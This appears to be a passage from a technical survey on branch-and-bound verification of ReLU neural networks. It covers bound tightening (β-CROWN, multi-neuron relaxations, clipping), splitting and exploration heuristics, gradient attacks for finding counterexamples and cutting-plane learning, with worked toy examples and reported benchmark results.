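A linear program keeps both lower lines, $0$ and $z$, and uses a solver to find the worst point that satisfies all the inequalities. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. A single lower line gives an equally tight bound once the slopes are optimised. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for fixed values of $l$ and $u$, the best choice of free parameters gives exactly the linear program's answer, so the solver's upper bound on $y$ is still 3.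 The solver also takes far longer than bound propagation, because linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel, whereas bound propagation consists of matrix products that a GPU does quickly.

### Carrying the splits into the bound

Inside a search tree, a linear program has another advantage over CROWN, because it can include the node's path condition as extra constraints. When the verifier fixes the first ReLU off, CROWN replaces it with 0. But CROWN's last step still maximises a linear formula over the whole box, including inputs where $a$ is positive and the ReLU is on. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN corrects this by using Lagrange multipliers to turn each constraint into a term of the formula.

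Take $x_1 + x_2/2$, the part of the bound on $r$ that varies. Its maximum on the box is 1.5, at $(1, 1)$. In the branch where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, that point is not allowed. For any $\beta \ge 0$ the quantity $-\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ is zero or positive throughout the branch, so adding it cannot make the formula too small:

$$x_1 + \frac{x_2}{2} \;\le\; (1 - \beta)\,x_1 + \left(\tfrac12 - \beta\right)x_2 \;\le\; |1 - \beta| + \left|\tfrac12 - \beta\right|.$$

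The last step again maximises over the whole box, which is easy. With $\beta = 0$ the bound is 1.5, as before. With $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 0.5, the exact maximum in the branch, reached at $(1, -1)$. With $\beta = 2$, a poor choice, the bound is 2.5, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

In a deep network, the split may concern a ReLU many layers from the input, where the constraint is not linear in $x$. β-CROWN therefore adds the multiplier during the backward pass, at the layer where the split was made. Wang and colleagues state the method for lower bounds on the safety margin. Let the row vector $A^{(i)}$ hold the coefficients of the bound in terms of layer $i$'s ReLU outputs, and let $W^{(i)}$ be that layer's weights. One step back is

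$$A^{(i-1)} = \left(A^{(i)} D^{(i)} + \beta^{(i)\top} S^{(i)}\right) W^{(i)}.$$

The diagonal matrix $D^{(i)}$ holds the slope of the line chosen for each ReLU. The diagonal matrix $S^{(i)}$ has $-1$ for each ReLU that the search has fixed on, $+1$ for each one fixed off, and 0 for the rest. A ReLU that is on has $z \ge 0$ and one that is off has $z \le 0$, so their respective terms, $-\beta z$ and $\beta z$, are never positive. The extra terms therefore never raise the formula's value inside the branch, and it remains a lower bound there. Without them, the step is plain CROWN.

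When the pass reaches the input, the bound is the minimum of $(k + P\beta)^\top x + q^\top\beta + c$ over the box. Here $k$ and $c$ are what CROWN would have produced, and $P$ and $q$ record the effect of each multiplier. If the box has centre $x_0$ and extends $\epsilon$ in every direction, the minimum is

$$g(\beta) = -\epsilon\,\lVert k + P\beta \rVert_1 + (P^\top x_0 + q)^\top \beta + k^\top x_0 + c,$$

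where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. This function is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. After each step, the method resets any negative multiplier to 0. It can optimise the slopes $\alpha$ at the same time.

The multipliers can also detect infeasible nodes. The infeasible leaf from the previous section has $x_1 \ge 0.5$, both ReLUs off and a calculated output of 2. Giving each of the two constraints the multiplier $\beta$ changes the bound to $2 - \beta(a + b) = 2 - 2\beta x_1 \le 2 - \beta$. This bound falls without limit as $\beta$ grows, and it is below the threshold of 1.5 once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. β-CROWN uses this to make branch and bound complete without calling a linear-programming solver at the leaves.

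Multipliers tighten the bound only when the worst point lies outside the branch. In the original example, the child with $a \ge 0$ reached its bound of 3 at $(1, 1)$. That point satisfies the constraint, so no choice of $\beta$ lowers the bound.

β-CROWN can go beyond the linear program by also improving $l$ and $u$ in the hidden layers, which the program takes as fixed numbers. Each hidden neuron then needs its own slopes and multipliers, on the order of $L^2 d^2$ variables for $L$ layers of $d$ neurons. Wang and colleagues share them within a layer to reduce this to $L^2 d$. According to Zhou and colleagues, the cost is still too high in practice, and existing implementations compute the hidden bounds once at the start and then optimise only the output bound.

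### Bounding several ReLUs together

The bound of 3 treats the two ReLUs as if each could be at its worst independently. A joint relaxation adds an inequality about both outputs. To find one here, compare the sum of the outputs with $(a + b)/2$ in each of the four activation patterns:

- both on: the difference is $(a + b)/2 = x_1$,
- only the first on: $(a - b)/2 = x_2$,
- only the second on: $(b - a)/2 = -x_2$,
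- both off: $-(a + b)/2 = -x_1$.

None of these exceeds 1, and therefore

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) \le \frac{a + b}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 1 \le 2.$$

Adding the two separate lines gives the same formula, but with a constant of 2 instead of 1. The joint inequality prunes the root, so the search visits one node instead of five. Deriving the inequality still required checking the same four patterns as the leaves of the tree, but only for two ReLUs in isolation, and the result remains valid however the search later splits the rest of the network. However, the number of patterns doubles with each ReLU added to the group, and a layer contains a great many possible groups.

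Ferrari and colleagues built joint inequalities into branch and bound with a verifier called MN-BaB, which enforces them by multipliers in the same backward pass. In the example, a multiplier $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 on the joint inequality gives

$$y \le (1 - \gamma)(x_1 + 2) + \gamma(x_1 + 1) \le 3 - \gamma,$$

so gradient ascent on $\gamma$ moves the bound from 3 down to 2.

Cutting planes generalise this further. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that all real executions satisfy but some points of the relaxation violate, and it may connect neurons in different layers. GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, takes cuts from a solver for mixed-integer programs (linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, here one on-or-off variable per ReLU) and adds them to bound propagation. A later method, BICCOS, derives cuts from subtrees that the search has already pruned. Zhou and colleagues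 ran these tools on the same hardware. On oval22, a benchmark of small image classifiers, β-CROWN verified 67% of the problems in 29 seconds on average, and GCP-CROWN verified 83% in 64 seconds. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the share verified rose only from 71.0% to 71.5%. The average times cover solved problems only, so part of the increase in time comes from harder problems that β-CROWN did not finish.

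### Many cheap nodes or a few expensive ones

A tighter bound prunes earlier but takes longer to compute, which leaves less time for other nodes. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness problems for each of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per problem. These are the results for the Base network. All three verifiers use the same rule to choose splits.

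| Bounding method | Nodes per problem | Seconds per problem | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| Relaxation tighter than the triangle, on a GPU | 12,005 | 382 | 7% |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |

The linear program needed about 2.3 seconds per node and β-CROWN about 0.0004 seconds. The node counts do not measure how large a tree each method needs, because a slow verifier visits few nodes before it runs out of time. The hardware also differed, since Wang and colleagues took the competitors' figures from earlier reports. Even so, β-CROWN was more than 5,000 times faster per node, so it could visit many more nodes because of looser bounds and still finish sooner.

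Running CROWN quickly on a GPU was not enough by itself. *Fast and Complete* did this without the split constraints, needed 695 seconds on the same problems, and timed out on 17% of them. On the Deep network, where hardly any runs timed out and so the node counts are comparable, it visited 2,455 nodes per problem, compared with 205 for β-CROWN.

Computing one very tight bound worked less well than combining faster bounds with branch and bound. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can capture relations between neurons that linear bounds miss. In a test on 200 images, a semidefinite verifier proved a digit classifier robust on 43.4% of them and took more than 20 hours per image. CROWN alone proved 1.0% in a tenth of a second per image, and β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. The classifier could have been robust on at most 76.5% of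 the images, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

Ferrari and colleagues found in 2022 that spending more computation on each node can be worthwhile. They argued that a single split achieves little in a network with many unstable ReLUs, and they tested their verifier, MN-BaB, on networks trained for higher accuracy than the usual benchmarks, which tends to leave more ReLUs unstable. On one of these networks, joint inequalities reduced the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude. The average time fell much less, from 247 to 213 seconds, because each node took longer to process and most of the average came from timeouts, which take equally long with either method. Of the first 100 test images, MN-BaB verified 47 with the joint inequalities and 42 without.

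With a splitting rule designed for these inequalities, MN-BaB verified 55 images, compared with 52 for β-CROWN. On a larger network, MN-BaB verified 23 of the 70 images on which attacks had failed, and β-CROWN verified 18. On the smallest networks, all the branch-and-bound tools did worse than ERAN, which combines joint relaxations with a mixed-integer solver.

### Cheaper tightening since 2025

Recent work tries to gain precision with little extra computation. Kouvaros and colleagues obtain the same bounds as ordinary backward substitution with less work. A verifier needs $l$ and $u$ only for unstable ReLUs, so it can stop computing a ReLU's bounds once it knows the ReLU is stable. After each step back, their method inserts the fast forward formulas to check whether they already prove this. In the extended example, suppose that $r$ feeds another ReLU. One step back, $r$ is a sum of two ReLU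 outputs and so cannot be negative. The ReLU it feeds is therefore always on, and the method can skip the remaining steps.

The test takes time, so a rule estimates at each layer whether it will save more time than it takes. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, the bounding time for 50 properties fell from 16,056 to 9,976 seconds. On ResNet34, which has 21.8 million, it fell from 46,238 to 29,866 seconds. Inside a complete verifier, the largest time saving on ResNet18 was about a quarter. The method works best with few inputs, and these properties vary only one, the brightness of the image. When the allowed change in brightness was large, neither version verified any properties and the saving was about 2%.

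Clip-and-Verify reuses formulas that the verifier has already computed. At the root of the two-ReLU example, CROWN finds $y \le x_1 + 2$. This is too weak to prune the node, but it does prove that every input with $x_1 \le 0.5$ is safe, so the verifier can cut these inputs off and keep only the box with $x_1$ in $[0.5, 1]$. There $a$ and $b$ both lie in $[-0.5, 2]$, the upper lines have slope 0.8, and

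$$y \le 0.8(a + b) + 0.8 = 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \le 2.4.$$

This is below 2.5, and the search ends without a split.

Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping. For a constraint $g^\top x + h \le 0$ it computes the smallest box around the remaining inputs by a direct formula. If $g_i > 0$, for instance, the new upper limit for $x_i$ is

$$-\frac{1}{g_i}\Big(h + \sum_{j \ne i} \min_{x_j} g_j x_j\Big),$$

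unless the old limit was already lower. When the search splits on ReLUs, the constraints come from the splits. In a branch that fixes $z \ge 0$, any upper formula for $z$ must also be at least 0, and this is a linear inequality in the inputs.

Complete clipping uses the constraint itself instead of a box to tighten the bounds of selected hidden neurons. Like β-CROWN, it uses one multiplier per constraint, but it finds the best multiplier without gradient ascent. The bound $|1 - \beta| + |\tfrac12 - \beta|$ from the earlier example is made of straight pieces that meet at $\beta = \tfrac12$ and $\beta = 1$, so one of these points must minimize it. In general, each input adds at most one such point, and sorting the points is enough to find the minimum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for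 a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

Node counts and running time are only loosely connected in these results. The table covers three benchmarks with input splits: the ACAS Xu networks, controllers that must keep a physical system stable (lsnc), and networks for tasks in computer systems (nn4sys). Both versions solved the same number of problems on each benchmark.

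| Benchmark | Nodes, relaxed | Nodes, complete | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 | 169 |
| lsnc | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 | 84 |
| nn4sys | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 | 2,846 |

On lsnc, the verifier needed 142 million nodes without clipping, and complete clipping removed 96% of them. However, complete clipping took only 14% less time than relaxed clipping on lsnc, and more than twice as long on nn4sys. Its extra precision helped most on the hardest problems, which require proving stability over large regions. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the verifier found no proof within three days without clipping, but found one in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

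With ReLU splits, the gains were smaller but fairly consistent. On 200 problems for classifiers with 100 image categories, clipping raised the number proved from 119 to 126 for β-CROWN and from 121 to 131 for BICCOS. At most 168 could be proved, because attacks had found counterexamples to the rest.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, return to joint inequalities but use very few to limit the computation. They choose two or three unstable neurons in one layer, using the kind of score that other verifiers use to decide where to split. A group of $d$ neurons has $3^d - 2d - 1$ combinations of signs to consider, or 4, 20 and 72 for groups of two, three and four, so they stop at three. For each inequality, the method computes the constant in every on-or-off case and keeps the loosest, as in the derivation of $x_1 + 1$ above. It does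 this only before the first split and uses DeepPoly for all later nodes.

The method was added to Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, and tested on 344 robustness problems for digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours each. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone, 301 with a few joint inequalities, and 94 with joint inequalities for nearly all neurons. The difference was largest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where Marabou solved 33 of 100 problems with DeepPoly alone, 98 with a few joint inequalities, and none with the full set. The full set did better than the partial set on one network, which multiplies neuron values together, solving all 36 problems instead of 29. On easy problems DeepPoly alone was usually faster, because the search could finish without the tighter bounds. The experiments compared versions of Marabou on dual-core machines, so they do not show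 whether a few joint inequalities at the root would help a GPU verifier that can process thousands of nodes per second.

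## What does the search do when the bound is too loose?

When a bound is too loose to settle a subproblem, the verifier has to split the subproblem. It must choose where to split and which subproblem to examine next, and it can keep information from closed parts of the search tree. A bad choice can make the tree orders of magnitude larger, but it cannot make a sound verifier give a wrong answer.

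### Choosing a ReLU

The deeper network from the previous section shows how much one split can matter. Its first layer computes $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, its second computes $p = A + B$ and $q = A - B$, and its output is $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$. The true maximum of $r$ is 4, and working backwards with linear bounds gives 4.5. Suppose that any output above 4.2 is unsafe, so the verifier cannot prune the root. Since $p$ is never negative, three ReLUs are unstable. These are the bounds after each possible split:

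| ReLU to split | Bound on $r$ when it is off | Bound on $r$ when it is on |
|---|---|---|
| the one with input $a$ | 2 | 4.5 |
| the one with input $b$ | 4 | 4 |
| the one with input $q$ | 3 | 4 |

A split on $b$ or $q$ lets the verifier prune both children, and the search ends after three nodes. A split on $a$ leaves one child with a bound of 4.5, so the verifier has to split again and visits five nodes in total.

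Verifiers usually choose which ReLU to split using a score that is quick to compute. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes several that are available in the verifier Marabou. With one of them, polarity, the verifier picks the ReLU whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero, because splitting a lopsided range tends to give one child with hardly any tightening. Here polarity gives a tie, since $a$, $b$ and $q$ all range over $[-2, 2]$.

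BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, uses one backward pass to estimate how much fixing each ReLU would improve the bound. In a network without biases (added constants), the estimate reduces to the ReLU's coefficient in the bound times the constant in its upper line. The three constants are all 1, and the coefficients are 1.5 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 1 for $q$, so BaBSR picks $a$, the worst of the three. The constant measures the line's error at an input of zero, but the bound on $r$ is highest at $(1, 1)$, where $a$ is 2 and its line has no error.

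Another rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses a quick score to shortlist candidates and then computes bounds for each candidate's children, as in the table. This is more reliable but requires extra bound calculations at every node.

DeepSplit (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) also counts a split's indirect effects, since fixing one ReLU can tighten the ranges of neurons in later layers. For example, if $b$ is off, then $B = 0$ and $q = A$, which is never negative. The ReLU after $q$ is then always on, so one split settles two ReLUs. Henriksen and Lomuscio reported that their tool ran one to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. It also used a new way of encoding splits for its linear-programming solver, so the speedup did not come from the splitting rule alone.

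### Using the spurious counterexample

For a linear bound on a box, the verifier can easily find the input where the bound is worst by setting each coordinate to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. If this input is a spurious counterexample, the verifier can check which relaxations made it look unsafe.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) turns this check into a splitting rule called DRG-BaB. The rule scores each ReLU by multiplying the size of its coefficient in the bound by the gap between its upper line and its true output at the spurious counterexample. In the example, the spurious counterexample is the worst input, $(1, 1)$. There $a$ and $q$ are both 2, where their lines are exact, so both ReLUs score 0. But $b$ is 0, where the line gives 1 instead of 0,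 so its ReLU scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. DRG-BaB therefore splits on $b$, and both children can be pruned.

Li and colleagues also give a case where the width of a neuron's range is misleading. One neuron ranges over $[-2, 18]$ and equals 8 at the spurious counterexample, where its gap is 1. Another has a narrower range, $[-4, 4]$, and equals 0 at the same point, but its gap is 2.

The score leaves out errors from lower lines because α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues built on, already adjusts the slopes of those lines by gradient ascent, whereas the two ends of the range completely determine the upper line. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, the verifier needed an average of 578 branches per problem with this score and 43,855 with a score that counted both kinds of error, over the problems solved with both.

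The comparison with other splitting rules is less favourable. The table gives averages per problem, with branches first and seconds second.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 / 9.8 | 8 / 7.1 | 6 / 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 / 25.2 | 52,884 / 30.9 | 19,768 / 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 / 40.7 | 48,757 / 29.4 | 34,936 / 26.1 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 / 8.5 | 996 / 9.6 | 651 / 8.4 |

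DRG-BaB used fewer nodes and less time than BaBSR on Deep and Base, but more of both on the other two networks. FSB had the fewest branches on all four networks and the shortest average time on three. A few hard problems dominate these averages. On Wide, the median problem needed only 3 to 5 branches with any of the rules, and DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems. Its averages there were worse because of a small number of very large trees.

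Li and colleagues tested two variants to see whether the location of the spurious counterexample matters. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the input box instead raised the average from 52,884 branches to 79,847 on Wide, but only from 8 to 11 on Deep. Replacing the bound's coefficients with the real network's gradient was far worse, at 310,939 branches on Deep. One reason is that the real gradient is zero through any ReLU that is off, so the score overlooks that ReLU even if its relaxation is causing the failure.

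### Learning a splitting rule

Different scores work well on different problems, and a user may ask hundreds of questions about the same network. Swisa and Katz therefore trained a splitting rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to a reward. The program receives each ReLU's current bounds, state and scores under several existing rules. It also receives the search depth, the number of splits so far and the number of ReLUs still open. It then chooses which ReLU to split and whether to try the on or off state first.

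The penalty for a split depends on the subtree that follows from it. With $k$ ReLUs still open, a full binary subtree would contain $2^k - 1$ splits. If the verifier closes the subtree after $m$ splits, the reward is

$$-\frac{m}{2^k - 1}.$$

With ten open ReLUs, the penalty is $5/1023$, or about 0.005, for closing the subtree after five splits, and 1 for searching all of it. Swisa and Katz first tried a penalty of 1 per split, but this gave the training too little guidance. Training from scratch also failed, so they had the program imitate the existing rules before letting it explore. Training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the queries.

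They tested the rule in Marabou on the four standard safety properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of one hour per query. To keep the comparison fair, all methods used the same existing rule for the first few levels of the tree.

| Splitting rule | Solved | Timeouts | Average seconds | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 23 | 693 | 839,000 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 25 | 776 | 779,000 |
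| Polarity | 143 | 27 | 771 | 795,000 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 63 | 1,347 | 1,184,000 |

The learned rule took about 10% less time than Polarity but needed about 5% more iterations of the solver's main loop. The same happened on robustness queries, where the learned rule solved 2,848 in an average of 328 seconds and Polarity solved 2,826 in an average of 349. The paper's abstract claims a substantial reduction in iterations as well as time, but its tables show no reduction in iterations against the best fixed rule. The time saved is small compared with the difference between Pseudo-Impact and any of the other rules. For the robustness queries, the training and test problems came from a single network, so these results provide little evidence about whether the rule transfers to other networks.

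### Cutting the inputs along a slanted line

Splitting the input box has a different weakness. A cut that halves the range of one input may never make a particular ReLU stable. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with the network $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$, whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. It outputs the larger of the two inputs, so the output is never above 1. Suppose that the verifier keeps halving the range of $x$ and looks each time at the half nearest 1. After $n$ cuts, the linear bound there is

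$$1 + \frac{1}{2^n + 1},$$

which is about 1.33 after one cut and 1.001 after ten. It never reaches 1, because the line $y = x$ still runs through the box and the ReLU is still unstable.

One cut along $y = x$ solves the problem. On one side, the ReLU is on and the output is $y$; on the other, it is off and the output is $x$. Both outputs are at most 1. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts as follows.

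1. It picks an unstable ReLU and takes the linear formulas in the inputs that bound the ReLU's input from below and above.
2. It cuts the input region where these formulas equal zero. In the example both formulas are $y - x$, so one cut is enough.
3. It changes coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, for instance to $y - x$ and $y + x$, and uses a linear-programming solver to find the range of each new coordinate.
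4. It computes bounds in the new coordinates, then again in the old ones, this time with the ReLU's state fixed.

The last step matters because the box in the new coordinates can be larger than the region it has to cover. In the example, the new coordinates alone still give a bound of 1.5. The second pass, with the ReLU known to be on, gives $y \le 1$.

In the first hidden layer, a cut of this kind is the same as a split on the ReLU. In later layers, the upper and lower formulas usually differ, so there can be three regions, in which the ReLU is certainly on, certainly off, or possibly either. DCut therefore has no general guarantee of finishing.

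Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves the range of one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the cases, and sometimes far fewer. In one case it closed 64 subproblems, while ReluVal closed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the cases, because it calls a linear-programming solver for every cut.

### Which subproblem to examine first

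The order in which a verifier visits subproblems makes little difference if the property holds. The verifier has to close every leaf before it can report a proof, and with a fixed splitting rule and fixed bounds, the tree is the same in any order. But if a counterexample exists, the search can stop as soon as it finds one, so a good order can let the verifier skip most of the tree.

Two tools from 2025 use this. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, and largely the same team followed it with Oliva, as Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues describe in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both rank an open subproblem by

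$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}}.$$

$K$ is the number of ReLUs, $\hat p$ is the subproblem's lower bound on the safety margin, and $\hat p_{\min}$ is the lowest such bound. Open subproblems have negative bounds, so the second fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for the subproblem that looks most unsafe. The first fraction gives priority to deep subproblems because their bounds contain less relaxation error, so a negative bound is more likely to indicate a real counterexample. Both tools set $\lambda$ to 0.5. In networks with thousands of ReLUs, the depth term is tiny (about 0.002 at depth 20 with 6,244 ReLUs), so the second term usually determines which subproblem is explored next.

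The score can be wrong, so always following it may trap the search in an unpromising part of the tree. ABONN avoids this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to divide their effort between good moves and neglected ones. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the larger value of

$$R + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the best score found below the child, $n$ is the number of nodes in the child's subtree, $N$ is the number in the parent's, and $c$ is 0.2. Take a parent with 100 nodes in its subtree. One child has 90 of them and a best score of 0.50, the other has 9 and a best score of 0.40. The values are about 0.56 and 0.60, so ABONN turns to the neglected child despite its lower score.

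Oliva has two versions. The greedy version always follows the score. The other uses simulated annealing, which means that at each step down the tree it sometimes picks a child at random, with a probability that shrinks as a "temperature" falls over time.

Both teams compared their tools with a baseline that used the same bounds and the same DeepSplit rule but explored the tree breadth-first, one level at a time. ABONN had 552 robustness problems and Oliva 690, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. These are the numbers of problems solved:

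| Network | Baseline and ABONN | Baseline and greedy Oliva |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 95 and 92 of 112 | 96 and 95 of 100 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 59 and 57 of 104 | 65 and 67 of 78 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 27 and 106 of 115 | 42 and 154 of 173 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 23 and 67 of 120 | 33 and 92 of 143 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 26 and 75 of 101 | 40 and 131 of 196 |

The largest speed-ups were about 25 times for ABONN and 81 times for Oliva. The median for Oliva was 2.2.

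For violated properties that both Oliva and the baseline solved, Zhang and colleagues report median speed-ups of about 2.5 on Base and 3 on Deep. For proved properties, Oliva took about as long as the baseline. Fukuda and colleagues plot violated and proved properties separately for two networks but don't state a speed-up for each. On the two-layer MNIST network, ABONN's times were less spread out than the baseline's for violated properties and almost the same as the baseline's for proved ones. On Deep, ABONN was clearly faster on violated properties and, unexpectedly, on proved ones too. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the new order led DeepSplit to choose better ReLUs, but they did not test this.

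All these gains are in time; neither team compares how many nodes its tool and the baseline visited. Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on a sample of 25 problems and found average speed-ups between 3.39 and 4.69 over the breadth-first baseline. At $\lambda = 1$ the score depends only on depth, so the search goes deep before going wide. Even that setting was on average at least 3.39 times as fast as the baseline, so most of the gain on this sample came from giving up breadth-first search rather than from judging which subproblem looked most unsafe. The two teams also ran α,β-CROWN, which solved fewer problems than their tools on all three CIFAR-10 networks, but they used an eight-core processor, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from a GPU.

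### Attacking the network directly

A verifier can also look for counterexamples without the tree, using a gradient attack. The attack starts at an allowed input and changes it step by step in the direction that makes the output less safe. It runs the real network, so any counterexample it finds is genuine. Finding one stops the search immediately, which saves both nodes and time. An attack on a safe property can only add time, since failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

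In the two-ReLU network from earlier, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and any output above 1.5 is unsafe. An attack that starts at $(0.2, 0.1)$ has both ReLUs on, so $y = 2x_1$ and the gradient leads towards $x_1 = 1$, where the output is 2. An attack that starts at $(-0.5, 0)$ has both ReLUs off, so the gradient is zero and the attack does not move.

Charon, which Anderson, Pailoor, Dillig and Chaudhuri presented in 2019, combines attacks with abstract interpretation in a search over input boxes. For each box, it first runs an attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, Charon tries to prove the box safe with an abstract domain. If that fails too, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each part. A policy learned from earlier problems chooses the domain and the cut, based partly on the point where the attack ended.

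Charon also stops searches that would otherwise never finish, such as the one on the two-ReLU network with a threshold of 2. It stops when an attack finds an input whose safety margin is at most a small number $\delta$. In that example it would report $(1, 1)$, where the margin is 0. As a result, some of the inputs it reports are close to being violations but aren't.

Henriksen and Lomuscio's VeriNet (2020) chooses the starting point of the attack more carefully. When its linear program fails to prove a subproblem safe, the solution includes an input that looks unsafe. If the real network is safe there, VeriNet starts a gradient search from that input. In the two-ReLU example, this method starts at $x_1 = 1$, which is already a real counterexample, and avoids the flat region around $(-0.5, 0)$. Henriksen and Lomuscio reported that, on networks that classify handwritten digits, VeriNet was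 about ten times faster than earlier complete verifiers on safe cases and about a thousand times faster on unsafe ones.

### Turning a pruned subtree into a constraint

Ordinary branch and bound discards a subproblem once it is closed. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) presents BICCOS, which keeps the combination of ReLU states that allowed the verifier to close the subproblem and writes it as a linear inequality.

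Give each ReLU a variable $z$ that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. In the two-ReLU network with the threshold at 2.5, suppose that the verifier has closed the subproblem where both ReLUs are on, because $y = 2x_1 \le 2$ there. No counterexample can then have both ReLUs on, so every counterexample satisfies

$$z_a + z_b \le 1.$$

Safe inputs may break this inequality, and many do. That is harmless, since the search is only looking for counterexamples. In general, if the verifier has closed a subproblem in which the ReLUs in a set $P$ are on and those in a set $M$ are off, the inequality is

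$$\sum_{i \in P} z_i - \sum_{i \in M} z_i \le |P| - 1.$$

The left side can reach $|P|$ only if every ReLU in $P$ is on and every ReLU in $M$ is off, so the inequality excludes exactly the combination that the verifier has closed.

The inequality can tighten a bound even where neither ReLU has been fixed. In the relaxation, $z_a$ and $z_b$ may take any value from 0 to 1, and a ReLU's output is at most $z$ times its upper limit, which is 2 for both. Therefore

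$$y \le 2z_a + 2z_b \le 2.$$

The root bound was 3 without the inequality. With it, the verifier could close the whole problem without another split.

The search cannot use the inequality this way inside the tree that produced it. By the time the verifier reaches the subproblem with both ReLUs on, it has already split the root. In every other open subproblem, at least one of the two ReLUs is off, so the inequality already holds and tightens nothing. The same is true in larger trees, because any two separate subproblems have opposite settings for the ReLU where their paths split.

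Zhou and colleagues found two ways around this. The first is to shorten the inequality. Suppose the verifier split on $b$ first and then closed the subproblem with $b$ on and $a$ off. The bound there, $y \le 2$, depends only on $a$ being off. BICCOS drops the decision about $b$, checks that the proof still works, and obtains $z_a \ge 1$. This inequality also applies on the other side of the first split, where $b$ is off, so the verifier can now treat $a$ as on there.

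When choosing which decisions to drop, BICCOS keeps every ReLU whose multiplier in the bound is positive, since its split is helping the proof. It ranks the rest by how much the bound improved when the search split on them, removes some of the lowest-ranked, and recomputes the bound. If the proof still works, it tries to remove more. It can also merge inequalities. For example, $z_a + z_b \le 1$ and $z_a - z_b \le 0$ together mean that $a$ must be off, whatever the state of $b$.

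The second way is to grow several small trees before the main search, each starting with different splits. An inequality from one tree is valid in all of them, and it can be useful in a tree that has not split on the same ReLUs. BICCOS then continues with one tree. It explores that tree breadth-first because subproblems near the root involve fewer decisions and give stronger inequalities, so the order of exploration matters even when the property holds.

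BICCOS mainly increases the number of problems solved, and it also saves time on the larger networks. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 200 categories, it proved 140 properties out of at most 157, while β-CROWN proved 135. Its average time per solved problem was 14 seconds, compared with 29 for β-CROWN. On CNN-B-Adv, a smaller network for CIFAR-10 images, BICCOS raised the share of images proved robust from 47.5% to 52.0% and the average time from 6.4 to 8.2 seconds. Adding the several-tree search and cuts from a mixed-integer solver raised these to 54.5% and 17.8 seconds. Some of the added time comes from harder problems that β-CROWN did not finish.

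### Learning clauses from conflicts

NeuralSAT, which Duong, Li, Nguyen and Dwyer introduced in 2023, records the same kind of information in logical clauses. It treats each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, splits on these variables using a procedure from logical solvers, and uses bounds on the network to check whether the current choices can still lead to a counterexample. If they cannot, the choices are in conflict, and NeuralSAT adds a clause that forbids the combination. For the subproblem with both ReLUs on, the clause is "$a$ is off or $b$ is off".

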